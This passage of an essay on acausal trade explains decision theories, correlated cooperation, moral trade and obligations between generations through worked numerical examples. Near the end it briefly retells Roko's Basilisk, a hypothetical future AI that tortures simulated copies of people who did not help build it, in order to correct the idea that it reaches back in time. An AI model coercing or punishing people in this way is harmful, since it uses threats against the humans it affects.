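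If the broadcast instead shows gardens she has already planted, her choice can causally affect his, and she might plant them to encourage him to build towers. But Ivo's choice can't affect hers. He already has three gardens and can have a fourth by keeping his labour for himself. Since he has already seen what she did, EDT agrees with CDT that he should keep his labour, and only something like updateless reasoning would tell him to build towers. So one party's reason for helping can be causal while the other's is acausal, as also happens between earlier and later generations.

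### Sorting the cases

Two of the cases below, quantum branches and shared customs, need some explanation. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results produces both, in branches that for practical purposes never interact again. The person who made the measurement has a successor in each branch, and the two successors share their whole history up to that point. In the customs case, two hikers carry their litter home from different mountains. The custom they grew up with is a common cause of what they do, but most hikers follow it out of habit or because they care about the mountain. A hiker's reason is acausal only if she carries her litter home because her choice is linked to what hikers like her do elsewhere.

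| Case | Silence? | Causal isolation? | Permanent separation? | Separate origins? | Is the reason for cooperating acausal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins in separate cells | Yes | Yes | No, each affects the other's sentence | No | Yes, if each cooperates because their choices match |
| Traders who signed a contract | No | Only if neither can wait to see what the other does | No | No | No, each wants to avoid a lawsuit |
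| An agent and a Newcomb predictor, after the forecast | Not necessarily | Yes | No, the forecast determines the agent's winnings | No | Yes, for an agent who takes one box because of the forecast |
| Agents who will always be beyond each other's light cones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if the early universe influenced both | Yes, if each helps because their choices are linked |
| Successors in different quantum branches | Yes, after the measurement | Yes | Yes, for practical purposes | No | Yes, if each helps because their choices are linked |
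| Strangers following a custom on different mountains | Usually | Usually | Not necessarily | No | Usually not |

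## When is cooperation a trade?

Twins in separate cells can have an acausal reason to cooperate, and so can rulers in separate galaxies. Armstrong would call both cases acausal trade. Others use the term only for parties who want different things, which seems to exclude the twins. The disagreement is easier to see if we keep the payoffs fixed and change only the players.

### One game, four pairs

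In a game Finnveden uses, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Neither can see or affect the other's choice. Each gains $2 if both pay, and nothing if neither does. If only one pays, that player loses $1 and the other gains $3. (Adding one to every figure gives Mara and Ivo's payoffs.) If Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to pay when she pays than when she doesn't, she can expect to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents, by paying.

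How much dependence she needs, and where it could come from, depends on who she and Bob are:

| Alice and Bob | Dependence needed | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies who support the same charity | None | Nothing has to |
| Copies who each want dollars for themselves | More than 1/3 | They are the same |
| Agents with different goals who decide in the same way | More than 1/3 | Correlation between their decisions |
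| Agents who differ in both goals and ways of deciding | More than 1/3 | Prediction |

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies who will give all their money to the same malaria charity. If Alice pays, the charity loses the $1 she would have given it and gains $3 from Bob. It ends up $2 better off whatever Bob does, so she should pay even if the dependence is zero. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would agree. Paying would be pointless only if Bob were certain to do the opposite of whatever she did.

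These copies have nothing to bargain about, because they want the same things. Ord (2015) observes in *Moral Trade* that most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, don't mind who brings about a good result. The copies could still have trouble coordinating. If the charity could use only one of the two gifts, they would want exactly one of them to pay, but they couldn't settle which one by reasoning identically.

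Treutlein finds that no trade is possible in his model if every agent is certain that all the others are of its own type. The model assumes that an agent's action is worth as much to others of its type as to the agent itself. This is true of the copies who support one charity, but not of copies who each want money for themselves, so the result doesn't cover the second case.

Copies who do want money for themselves face the same dilemma as the twins. Alice has a reason to pay only if she takes into account the dependence between their choices.

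She may not be sure that Bob is a copy. The *Appendix* to a LessWrong post on superrationality supposes that Bob will either certainly match her choice or choose independently. With Mara and Ivo's payoffs, she should cooperate if the probability of the first case is above one third, however likely an independent Bob would be to cooperate. With Hofstadter's payoffs, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, so the threshold rises from one third to one half as an independent Bob becomes more likely to cooperate.

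Now suppose Alice wants money for the malaria charity, Bob wants it for an art museum, and neither cares about the other's cause. If they decide in the same way, this is the kind of case evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on. The payoffs haven't changed, but Alice has less evidence about what Bob will do. A shared method gives them the same answer only if their circumstances are alike in the relevant ways. If the charity needed her last dollar tonight and the museum could wait, the same method might lead Bob to pay and Alice to refuse.

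If they also decide in different ways, Alice can't learn much about Bob by examining herself, so she has to predict him. Programs that cooperate once they have proved that the other will are an easy case, since they can read each other's code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs printing their answers at the same moment on separate computers, so that neither printed answer affects the other. Printing "defect" would not help either program, because the other could not have found a sound proof that a program that prints "defect" would cooperate.

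Alice and Bob would have to make equally reliable predictions with much less to go on.

### What counts as wanting different things

People often say that trade requires different values. Hofstadter's players met this condition even though they all wanted dollars, because each wanted dollars for themselves. An outcome in which Alice gets $5 and Bob gets nothing is the best one for her and the worst for him. The letter game was a dilemma because their interests conflicted in this way.

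Ord faced a similar ambiguity in defining *moral trade*, which he describes as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, Mary and Susan both believe that people should give special weight to their own families. They accept the same principle, but under it Mary should favour Mary's family and Susan should favour Susan's. Ord counts this as a difference in moral views and thinks it could lead to trade.

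We can make this precise by describing outcomes without words like "my" and "mine". Two agents have different values, in the sense that matters for trade, if they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. By this test, the copies who support the same charity have the same values, but the copies who each want their own dollars have different values, even though their minds are identical.

Exact copies can have different values, though this may seem odd. Two travellers with identical tastes would trade if one had all the bread and the other all the water. If we instead said that agents have the same values whenever they would describe their aims in the same words, then requiring different values for trade would exclude ordinary exchanges like this one.

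Two agents with different values can trade only if they agree on how to rank some outcomes. If they rank every outcome in exactly opposite orders, anything that helps one harms the other. In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out, and they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

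Suppose Rebecca and Christopher could not talk to each other. Each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does half as much good as a dollar for their own side, and that a dollar for the other side does as much harm as a dollar for their own side does good. If Rebecca gives her $1,000 to Oxfam instead of her side, she loses what she values at $500. Christopher gains what he values at $1,500, because her $1,000 no longer works against him and he values her gift to Oxfam at $500. The same holds if Christopher switches, so each should switch if the dependence is greater than one third. Two people on opposite sides of a bitter dispute can therefore face the same choice as Mara and Ivo.

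Differences in belief can have much the same effect as differences in values. Ord points out that many stock-market trades happen only because the buyer and seller disagree about what a share will be worth. Similarly, two agents who both want to save as many lives as possible might rank the same options differently because they disagree about which medicine works.

### When "do the same" stops naming an act

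Alice and Bob have so far been in equal positions. Now suppose that Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can pay $2 to give Alice $3. Each has to compare the cost of helping with the benefit they would receive:

- Alice gives up $1 for a chance of $3, so she needs a dependence above 1/3.
- Bob gives up $2 for a chance of $5, so he needs a dependence above 2/5.

(Dividing Alice's $1 by the $5 she gives Bob would measure how efficient her help is, which doesn't tell her whether it is worth her while.)

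If the dependence is 0.36 in both directions, Alice expects to gain 8 cents by paying, but Bob expects to lose 20 cents, so he refuses. If Alice can work this out, she no longer has reason to think that paying makes his help more likely, so she refuses too.

Alice and Bob may both be able to benefit if they change the terms. Suppose that the dependence is 0.38 and that Bob can help more or less, with his cost and Alice's benefit changing in proportion. He still expects to lose 10 cents on the original terms. But if he pays $1.80 to give Alice $2.70, he expects to gain 10 cents and she expects to gain nearly 3 cents. By Finnveden's test, some terms will benefit both of them if the dependence is above about 0.365.

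Alice and Bob now have to settle on the same terms without talking to each other. "Do what you would want the other to do" told the copies to pay, but it doesn't tell Bob how much to pay. If Alice pays $1 and gives Bob $5, he could do "the same" in several ways. With a dependence of one, the results would be:

| What "the same" means | Bob pays | Alice receives | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
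| Each gives up the same amount | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Each gains the same amount | $2.40 | $3.60 | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| Each gives the other the same amount | $3.33 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $1.67 |

All three rules sound fair, but Bob does best under the first and Alice under the last. With a dependence of only 0.5, giving up equal amounts would leave Alice 25 cents worse off on average than refusing. *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes cooperation between unlike agents as "a negotiation rather than a simple decision", because they can disagree about who should get most of the gains. Armstrong then assumes there is only one way to divide the gains, since the division doesn't affect the problem he is discussing.

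Economists who study moral reasoning have run into the same difficulty. In *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, Grillo (2026) considers people who choose whatever would be best for them if everyone behaved alike, and asks what "alike" should mean when their positions differ. In his example, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 can contribute to a public good, and each person's payoff is the total contributed multiplied by the income they keep. If each maximizes their own payoff, the richer one contributes 1.5 and gets 2.25, while the poorer one contributes nothing and gets 1.5.

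Suppose they decide that behaving alike means contributing the same fraction of income. Each would then want everyone to contribute half. The total rises to 2, but the poorer person's payoff falls to 1, from the 1.5 she would get without this kind of cooperation.

Grillo proposes that people behave alike when they gain equally compared with nobody cooperating. In the example, the richer person would contribute about 1.81 and the poorer about 0.19, and each would gain 0.125. This rule guarantees that cooperation benefits both of them, but it requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's. That is easy with dollars, but there is no obvious way to compare the value of a garden to Ivo with the value of a tower to Mara.

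They would also need to agree on what would happen without cooperation. It seems natural to assume that each would serve only itself, though a negotiator can sometimes get better terms by threatening to do something worse. Treutlein shows that if the outcome of such threats is the starting point, the Nash bargaining solution can leave someone worse off than if everyone had served themselves. He thinks coercion shouldn't matter in ECL, because isolated agents can't make explicit threats. But he leaves the question open, because they can't bargain explicitly either, and he still uses bargaining theory to predict what they will do.

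Inequality also makes dependence harder to establish. A copy of Alice only has to do what she does. An unequal partner has to find the principle she is using and apply it to different circumstances. The dependence may not even be the same in both directions. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about how likely each combination of choices is:

| | Bob helps | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice helps** | 18% | 32% |
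| **Alice refuses** | 2% | 48% |

Bob helps 36% of the time if Alice does and 4% of the time if she doesn't, so her dependence is 0.32. Alice helps 90% of the time if Bob does and 40% of the time if he doesn't, so his is 0.5. On the original terms, he has a reason to help and she doesn't, though they agree on every figure in the table. This couldn't happen if they were equally likely to help, as copies would be.

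### Narrow and broad uses of "trade"

Those who keep the word "trade" for agents with different aims can say that these differences are what create something to exchange. Treutlein gives an example in which two types of agent can each spend resources on either type's goal, with diminishing returns. The gains from cooperating shrink as agents become surer that everyone else is like them, and vanish when they are certain. How quickly they shrink depends on how steeply the returns diminish. (His own use of "acausal trade" is even narrower. He applies it to agents who reach agreement by simulating each other, although he also writes about "gains from trade" in ECL.)

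The narrow use of "trade" is also a useful reminder that agents who differ may have to agree on terms. But it draws an awkward boundary. Suppose two copies each want dollars for themselves, and then one decides to spend his winnings on a garden and the other on a tower. If we say they are now trading, we have to explain why, since neither the payoffs nor their reasons for paying have changed.

In the broad sense, trade includes all cooperation that relies on dependence between isolated choices. Both Armstrong's game against his own copy and a deal between strangers count. Finnveden uses "deal" and "trade" for cooperation between correlated agents, and Oesterheld writes about reaping the full "gains from trade". This definition has the advantage of treating cases with the same payoffs and threshold alike. It excludes the copies who support one charity, because dependence is no part of their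 reason for paying.

The broad use of "acausal trade" can mislead readers about how much to help, though it is harmless when the only question is whether to help. A deal with an unequal stranger requires both sides to arrive at the same terms, a problem that doesn't arise with a copy. A reader who has accepted the argument for cooperating with a copy might overlook this and think the deal with the stranger is just a less certain version of the same thing.

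### No offer, no acceptance, no payment

Someone could also object that none of this is trade, because nobody makes an offer, accepts one or pays. Contract law is a good way to test this objection, because common-law courts often have to decide whether two people have made an exchange or merely done each other favours.

Lewinsohn's *Paid on Both Sides* (2020) compares two theories of exchange. The first, which comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and remains the textbook view, is that two acts form an exchange if each person acts, or at least appears to act, to bring about what the other does. Mara can't bring about Ivo's towers in the ordinary sense. She might ensure them in Leslie's sense, but the textbook view still requires her to show Ivo what she is trying to do, and she has no way to do that.

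Failing this test may not matter much, because Lewinsohn thinks the theory is wrong. Two friends each want to join the army, but only if the other does. They shake hands on it and both enlist, each partly to get the other to enlist, yet nobody would say that they had traded enlistments. The example is also a problem for the broad use of "trade", because it shows that people can make their cooperation conditional on that of others without exchanging anything.

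On his own theory, an exchange consists of two payments. The parties understand that each act pays off the debt created by the other, and that afterwards neither will owe the other anything for these acts. This explains why a sale is an exchange and the friends' enlistment is not, and why someone who helps a stranger in distress and later receives chocolates as thanks hasn't sold their help.

Mara and Ivo could each think of their labour as given in exchange for the other's. If they could predict each other's thoughts well enough, they might even share an understanding of what they owed each other without ever expressing it. The idea of an exchange is less plausible on the correlation view, because when Mara's group plants gardens for Ivo's and gets towers from Oona's, no group is returning help to the group that helped it.

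Another difference is that the same work can count towards many acausal trades, because Ivo doesn't mind where the gardens are. Lewinsohn describes two shopkeepers who separately hire the same man to clear snow from the same car park. One has already paid him when the other gets the bill. Lewinsohn expects many readers to think that the second shopkeeper can refuse to pay, because clearing the snow once can't fulfil both contracts. But if a million distant rulers want gardens, Mara's three gardens please all of them, and each might build her three towers in return for the same year's work.

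The objection is partly right, because Mara and Ivo help each other but don't clearly buy each other's help. The comparison with trade still has some merit. Lewinsohn notes that David Hume and Adam Smith explained exchange as a way to get help from people who don't care about us, which is what acausal trade is supposed to do. But he finds their explanation too broad, because other kinds of reciprocity can serve the same purpose.

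Mara can be trading even if nothing ever reaches her, as moral trade shows. In Ord's main example, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals and Paul wants to reduce poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither hands anything to the other. Victoria gets what she wants when Paul gives up meat, just as Mara gets what she wants when towers go up in another galaxy. Economists' usual definition of trade covers such deals because economists count moral preferences along with all the others.

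But Victoria and Paul do make an agreement, and they ask each other once a year how it is going. Ord says they need two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal, which receipts or a deposit can help provide. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal, and courts and contracts do little to provide it. If Paul was going to give up meat anyway, Victoria's donations didn't change what he did.

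Mara needs something close to counterfactual trust when she asks how much the chance of Ivo helping depends on whether she helps. Unlike Victoria, who can ask Paul what he would have done, Mara has to work out alone what Ivo would do. She may not be able to rely on Ivo's morals either. Ord observes that, under most forms of consequentialism, people should break their side of a deal if there is no enforcement and they have no reputation to protect. Someone with a strict rule against breaking promises would be a more reliable partner, but Ivo has never promised Mara anything.

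Mara's threshold for planting gardens is one third whether or not we call the arrangement a trade. The word matters more for what she might expect about bargaining and refunds. A buyer can hold out for a lower price and hope the seller gives in. But if Mara holds out for better terms, this may be evidence that rulers who think as she does are holding out too, so she might not get the towers. If Ivo builds nothing, Mara may have misjudged him or been unlucky, but it is hard to see how he owes her anything, as a seller would owe a refund to a customer who paid for goods that never arrived.

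## Exchange with past and future people

One party to an acausal trade may live in the other's future, as Fox and his co-editors mention in their wiki article. Suppose Ivo lived on Mara's planet a thousand years before her. He spent his year's labour on three towers, hoping that whoever came after him would plant gardens. The towers already stand when Mara is born, and nothing she does can affect whether he built them. Does she have any reason besides gratitude to plant the gardens?

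### A debt to the dead

In *What We Owe the Past*, Chen (2022) imagines a conservationist who cares most about the diversity of species and leaves money for rainforests in her will. In 2100 her grandchildren laugh as they read it. They have covered the earth with six species chosen for cuteness, and they spend her money on exterminating nearly all the others. Chen thinks we have obligations to people in the past, who far outnumber those alive today, as well as to people in the future.

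Trade comes up only in a footnote. Justis, who had commented on a draft, suggested that a person's earlier and later selves could trade acausally. Each self would honour the strong commitments of earlier selves, up to a point, and could then expect later selves to honour its own. Chen committed himself to weekly Mass when he was confirmed as a Catholic at 17. At 27 he had doubts but still went at least 95% of the time, partly because he wanted his 37-year-old self to take the commitments he held at 27 seriously. He liked Justis's suggestion but avoided the term "acausal trade", which he wasn't sure he understood. The EA Forum still lists the post under acausal trade.

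A LessWrong reader of *What We Owe the Past* extended the argument to other people. In their view, past people were more likely to take our preferences into account if they expected us to honour theirs, which should create plenty of opportunities for trade.

A trade only requires that people care, while they are alive, about what happens after they die, as Mara does about towers she will never see. So a trade is possible even though the dead no longer have experiences, which some critics gave as a reason we can't benefit them.

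*Announcing What The Future Owes Us*, a spoof that Chen lists among his inspirations, promises a book about how future people can repay us acausally. One reader replied seriously that future people repay us by creating many of the things we want to exist. That may be true, but it gives us no extra reason to help anyone if they would create those things whatever we did.

### A chain of generations

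Suppose each generation can spend 1 unit of wealth to carry out a wish of the generation before it, and values having its own wish carried out at 3 units. If they all do this, every generation between the first and the last spends 1 and gains 3. The people each generation helps are dead and can't repay it. As in Drescher's argument, the help comes from someone else, in this case people who haven't been born yet.

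A generation therefore has to consider what its choice implies about its successors' choice. Suppose its successors are 70% likely to honour its wish if it honours its predecessors' wish, and 30% likely if it doesn't. The dependence is the difference between these probabilities, 0.4, so a generation that honours its predecessors' wish gives up 1 and gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. Honouring the wish is worthwhile whenever the dependence exceeds one third.

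An EA Forum reader of *What We Owe the Past* reasoned similarly about a single life. If Chen won't keep at 27 the commitments he made at 17, he has strong evidence that he will abandon his present ones by 37. This threatens any plan that takes more than ten years.

The exchange becomes worse for later generations as wishes accumulate. Suppose there are twenty generations, and each gives up 1 unit of value for every earlier generation's wish, which gives that earlier generation 3 units. The fifteenth generation gives up 14 units and gains 15, but the sixteenth gives up 15 and gains only 12. The sixteenth would do better to stop, even if all the generations' choices matched perfectly. Another EA Forum reader worried that asking too much of future generations may lead them to abandon the arrangement. Chen also thinks the obligation is limited, and looks for undemanding ways to meet it, such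 as visiting graves and upholding wills.

### Which wishes to honour

One critic pointed out on the EA Forum that many of our ancestors would have hated racial equality and the acceptance of homosexuality. Our descendants may likewise ban factory farming against the wishes of many people alive today. A LessWrong commenter said he would carry out his parents' last wishes only if they were reasonably close to his own values.

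This rule would keep him from doing anything he found repugnant, but it isn't worth much as a trade. If later people follow it too, they will carry out only the wishes they share, most of which they would have carried out anyway. A generation gains from the chain only if its successors sometimes do things for its sake that they wouldn't otherwise do, and it can hardly expect this if it never does the same for its predecessors.

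The case for breaking a promise to a past self is stronger when the promise rested on a mistake. One LessWrong commenter imagined a man who vows at 20 to give monthly to a charity that installs play pumps, and learns at 30 that the charity does more harm than good. His younger self wanted to improve the world and wouldn't have made the vow had he known. But people can abuse this reasoning. Chen gives the example of promising himself to go to the gym and then feeling lazy a week later. He now thinks breaking the promise is a good idea, but that hardly shows that his earlier self would agree.

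### The last generation

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a generation that knows it is the last should keep its wealth. Its predecessors have already acted, and it has no successors whose behavior its own choice could be evidence of.

If all the generations follow EDT and all know which will be the last, nobody honours anyone's wishes. Cooperation fails from the last generation backwards, as it did in Oesterheld's line of players once they knew their positions.

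In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of problems he couldn't solve, Yudkowsky wrote that his theory worked only when he could treat the other party's choice as a function of his own, either because the problem stipulated this or because the parties were in symmetrical positions. The last generation is in a different position from all the others, so the generation before it can't rely on symmetry.

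The chain can continue under EDT if nobody knows when it will end. If each generation thinks it has a 5% chance of being the last, it needs a dependence of at least 1/(3 × 0.95), or about 0.35, on any successors it has. If that chance exceeds two thirds, even perfect dependence isn't enough.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent compares policies as though it didn't yet know which generation it belonged to. With ten generations, the first of which has no predecessors to honour, the averages are:

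| Policy | Total spent | Total gained | Average net gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody honours a wish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone except the last generation does | 8 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Everyone does, including the last generation | 9 | 27 | 1.8 |

So the updateless agent honours the wish even if it turns out to be in the last generation. It loses 1 by doing so, but the same policy would have gained it 3 if it had been in the generation before.

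This calculation treats the agent as though it might have been born into any of the ten generations, with whatever wishes people had at the time. Armstrong rejects agreements that are supposed to bind agents before they exist, and thinks the arguments for them only look like the usual arguments for UDT. On his view, it should matter when the last generation found out that it was the last. Suppose people grow up not knowing whether a comet will hit, and decide to honour their predecessors' wishes either way. When they decide, they have something to gain from this policy, because their own successors might be the last generation instead. People born after astronomers announced the comet never have anything to gain from it.

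### Example, teaching and law

Real generations resemble their successors, but they also raise them and write many of the laws those successors live under. One LessWrong commenter thought respect for ancestors was probably justified by "some sort of acausal-negotiation". Another replied that the reasoning wasn't truly acausal, because he wouldn't expect his treatment of his elders to affect how his children treated him if the children weren't watching.

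The law gives the dead more direct influence. According to *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, charitable trusts can last forever, with trustees and courts carrying out the founder's wishes and investment returns adding to the fund. The philosopher Barry Lam, as summarised by the Capital Research Center, thinks we allow this because we want our own values to outlive us. This is a kind of exchange between generations, but it doesn't have to be acausal, because keeping the institutions going helps cause later people to carry out our wishes.

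In *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that many people would set up trusts to pay distant descendants for remembering their names or praying to their gods. Courts often refuse to enforce such arrangements, partly because of a rule that limits how long a will can control property. Hanson would like courts to enforce them. Descendants would then be paid for praying, so even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would have a reason to pray.

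One can separate the acausal part by asking whether a generation would still have a reason to honour its predecessors' wish if no successor could learn what it did. Suppose successors are 80% likely to honour a generation's wish if that generation openly honoured its predecessors' wish, and 30% likely if it openly refused, so the dependence is 0.5. Suppose also that if the generation acts in secret, these probabilities are 55% and 45%, so the dependence is only 0.1.

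The public example therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5, assuming that the remaining 0.1 is the same in both cases. The example is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 that the generation gives up by honouring the wish, so a follower of CDT would honour it in public. In secret, only the acausal link remains, and it is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The generation would then lose 0.7 on average by honouring the wish, even under EDT.

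The test also has to exclude all other causal routes. For example, people who get used to breaking promises to the dead may raise their children differently, even if the children never hear about the broken promises.

Even when the other party will never find out, people may also cooperate for reasons that have nothing to do with trade. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, you agree to mow a lawn for an absent friend who will never find out whether you did it. The friend then dies. Many people would still mow the lawn because they had said they would, or because they were fond of their friend. To find out whether they also had an acausal reason, we would have to ask whether they would be less willing to mow it if they thought their choice was unconnected with anyone else's.

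It matters whether we honour past people's preferences for causal or acausal reasons, because a causal goal can often be reached more easily by other means. An EA Forum critic doubted that honouring past people's preferences was the best way to get future people to honour ours. Writing a persuasive case for respecting our preferences might work better. But if the link is acausal, persuasive writing can't replace honouring past people's preferences.

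### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's story of the man dying in the desert involves both causal contact and prediction. In Yudkowsky's version, you are the dying hitchhiker and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces. Both of you are perfectly selfish. Ekman will drive you to town if you pay him $100 from a cash machine there. You say yes, although you will have no reason to pay once you are safe. He sees that you are lying and drives away without you.

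The entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* attributes the difficulty to timing, because the sacrifice comes after the benefit. You and Ekman have plenty of causal contact, since your face affects his forecast, his driving gets you to the cash machine, and he could spend your $100. But your decision in town can't affect whether he rescued you. His forecast links the decision to the rescue.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that your decision and Ekman's are correlated because he bases his on yours, as a Newcomb predictor does. He therefore doesn't have to think as you do. In that paper, the hitchhiker values the risk of dying at minus a million dollars. With so much at stake, being someone who would pay is worthwhile even if the driver is a poor judge of faces. Suppose a driver rescues 51% of the people who would pay and 50% of those who wouldn't. Being someone who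 would pay then adds a 1% chance of rescue, which is worth $10,000, and costs $51 on average.

Once you are in town, though, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. Under CDT, paying achieves nothing for you. Under EDT, paying would be good news if you didn't know whether you had been rescued, but you can see the cash machine, so you already know you were. An updateless agent pays, because paying is part of the policy that gets people out of the desert.

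Yudkowsky and Soares regard this case as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They suspect that people find paying the driver more natural because dying in the desert is vivid or because the story has moral overtones. One of their arguments is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Suppose a hitchhiker who follows EDT has to decide about the payment with his eyes shut, not knowing whether he is in the car or still in the desert. He agrees to pay, because agreeing is evidence that the driver has picked him up. If he were going to open his eyes first, he would refuse, and a driver who foresaw this would leave him behind, so he is better off keeping them shut.

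In the EA Forum discussion, a woman described a similar case. She wrote that she was happier now because she knew her partner would carry on some of her projects if she died. They lived together and had dated for many years, so he would have found it hard to convince her of this if it weren't true. She benefits before he has to do anything, and the benefit depends on how well she can predict him.

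### When the partner has already acted

Mara knows that Ivo built her three towers. She can have a fourth if she builds one instead of planting gardens in return, so it is unclear what she would gain by planting them.

Schwarz makes this objection in a case about blackmail. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the victim should refuse to pay even one dollar to avoid ruin, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed and can't now choose not to have been. Mara likewise can't choose whether Ivo built the towers.

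In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he is very glad to exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant staying childless, the man might well never have been born, so following FDT means having children. He ends up miserable for the sake of a birth that has already happened, while followers of CDT stay childless and have much better lives.

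*Defending Functional Decision Theory* responds to the general objection by arguing that we shouldn't treat a prediction as fixed while we deliberate. The predictor ran a model of the agent's way of deciding, so whatever the agent decides now, the model decided earlier. Defenders also say it would be fairer to assume that the father followed whichever theory his son follows. A son who follows CDT would then probably never have been born. But this son has been born, and someone who shares Schwarz's intuition will say that he can still enjoy a life without children.

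The updateless reply accepts that Mara gains nothing more from Ivo by planting now. It asks which policy would have served her best before she knew whether the towers were there. Suppose Ivo builds with probability r1 if she is someone who would plant on finding towers, and r0 if she isn't. She builds a tower of her own whenever she doesn't plant. The planting policy then gives her 3 × r1 + (1 − r1) towers on average, and refusing gives her 4 × r0 + (1 − r0). The planting policy is better when

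r0/r1 < 2/3.

If r1 is 30% and r0 is 10%, she can expect 1.6 towers with the planting policy and 1.3 without it. The dependence is 0.2, which wouldn't have been enough for the original Mara. This Mara needs less because she can see whether Ivo has helped, so she never plants gardens for someone who hasn't.

Some charitable funders face a similar choice. According to an EA Forum commenter, people occasionally ask a funder to pay for work they have already done, saying they did it only because they predicted the funder would pay. Paying them has the ordinary benefit of encouraging others. Chen, who favours more funding of this kind, attributed perhaps 80% of his support to its effects and 20% to the view that it is a just way to repay the past. If the funder were about to close and nobody else would ever hear of the payment, the funder might still feel a moral duty to pay, but any self-interested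 reason would have to be the updateless one.

The updateless reply works only if the earlier person's choice depended on what the later one would do. The applicants had presumably studied the funder, but most of the dead knew nothing about us. William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. A fellow of the college, quoted by a reader of Hanson's post, admits to feeling a little guilty that it now has one chaplain and no clerks, and that it says two prayers a year for its founder.

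If the fellows value the college a thousand times as much as they would mind saying the prayers, they would have had reason to keep praying even if Wykeham had been only slightly less likely to found a college for people who would let the prayers lapse. But it is hard to see how he could have predicted six centuries ahead whether the fellows would keep praying, and he did in fact found the college for fellows who stopped.

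Past people may not have been looking for a trade. One EA Forum commenter observed that superrationality is a recent idea, and doubted that even Calvinists who leaned towards EDT would have been suitable partners. He suggested that we may instead be making a commitment and hoping it is strong enough to bind later generations. A participant in the discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* described acausal trade as many parties, including parties at different times, carrying out one shared policy. A single person already does this to a large extent from one day to the next. Starting is much harder for people who never thought about each other, though Wykeham did at least think about the fellows.

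## Common mistakes about acausal trade

People might mistakenly think that a ruler who plants gardens for a predecessor who died a thousand years ago is trying to influence him. They misread acausal trade in several other ways too, and most of these misreadings are partly true.

### Reaching into the past

CodeSOTA's *Roko's Basilisk* retells a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it. In this retelling, the AI "reaches back through time" by simulating these people and torturing the copies.

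Nothing in the story travels back in time. By the time the AI exists, its victims have already either helped or not, and punishing them can't change that. If someone gives money to AI research out of fear, the fear came from a story they had read, and they would have felt it even if nobody ever built the AI.

The parties to an acausal trade can't send each other messages. One LessWrong contributor suggested that simulating a conversation partner might be a form of communication, but another replied that a simulation can't give you information you had no other way of working out. If Mara simulates a mathematician to learn the millionth digit of pi, her own computer has to calculate the digit. Likewise, if she imagines Ivo promising her towers, she learns only how her picture of him behaves.

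A choice can still be good evidence about something already settled, such as the letters in Hofstadter's sealed envelopes, and some decision theories treat this as a reason to act.

### Simulating one's partner

A LessWrong reader once asked whether acausal trade meant that humanity should simulate other agents who would like to be simulated and would simulate us in return. The answer was that humans should give another agent what it wants if that agent would give humans what they want under other conditions. Simulation came up only because an agent might be a program, and running the program might be a way to give it what it wants. Ivo wants gardens, so Mara can give him what he wants without simulating anything.

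She might simulate him to find out what he will do, but Critch prefers short proofs, which avoid the endless regress of mutual simulation. He recommends a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "Mara and Ivo both help", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each of them helps if they can prove that □x implies x. The proof that both help then takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
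2. □x → □(□x → x), because anything that follows from a provable statement is also provable.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which states the rule that both of them follow.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the first four lines prove line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 3 assumes that Ivo follows the rule, which Mara can't check.

*Are we so good to simulate* suggests that abstract reasoning would supply most of the information for acausal trade, but with diminishing returns, so some simulation could still be worthwhile. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong guide for anxious readers, mentions arguments that superintelligences would use neither proofs nor simulations, or would mix several techniques.

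### Needing a multiverse

Many discussions of acausal trade start from a multiverse, though few people argue outright that the trade requires one. *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* summarises a 2012 talk in which Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, imagined superintelligences in disconnected parts of the multiverse simulating one another, perhaps to trade. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) also had "multiverse-wide" in its original name.

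LessWrong's editors point out that two agents can be cut off from each other simply because neither knows where the other is. In Armstrong's simplest model, the two agents are in separate rooms.

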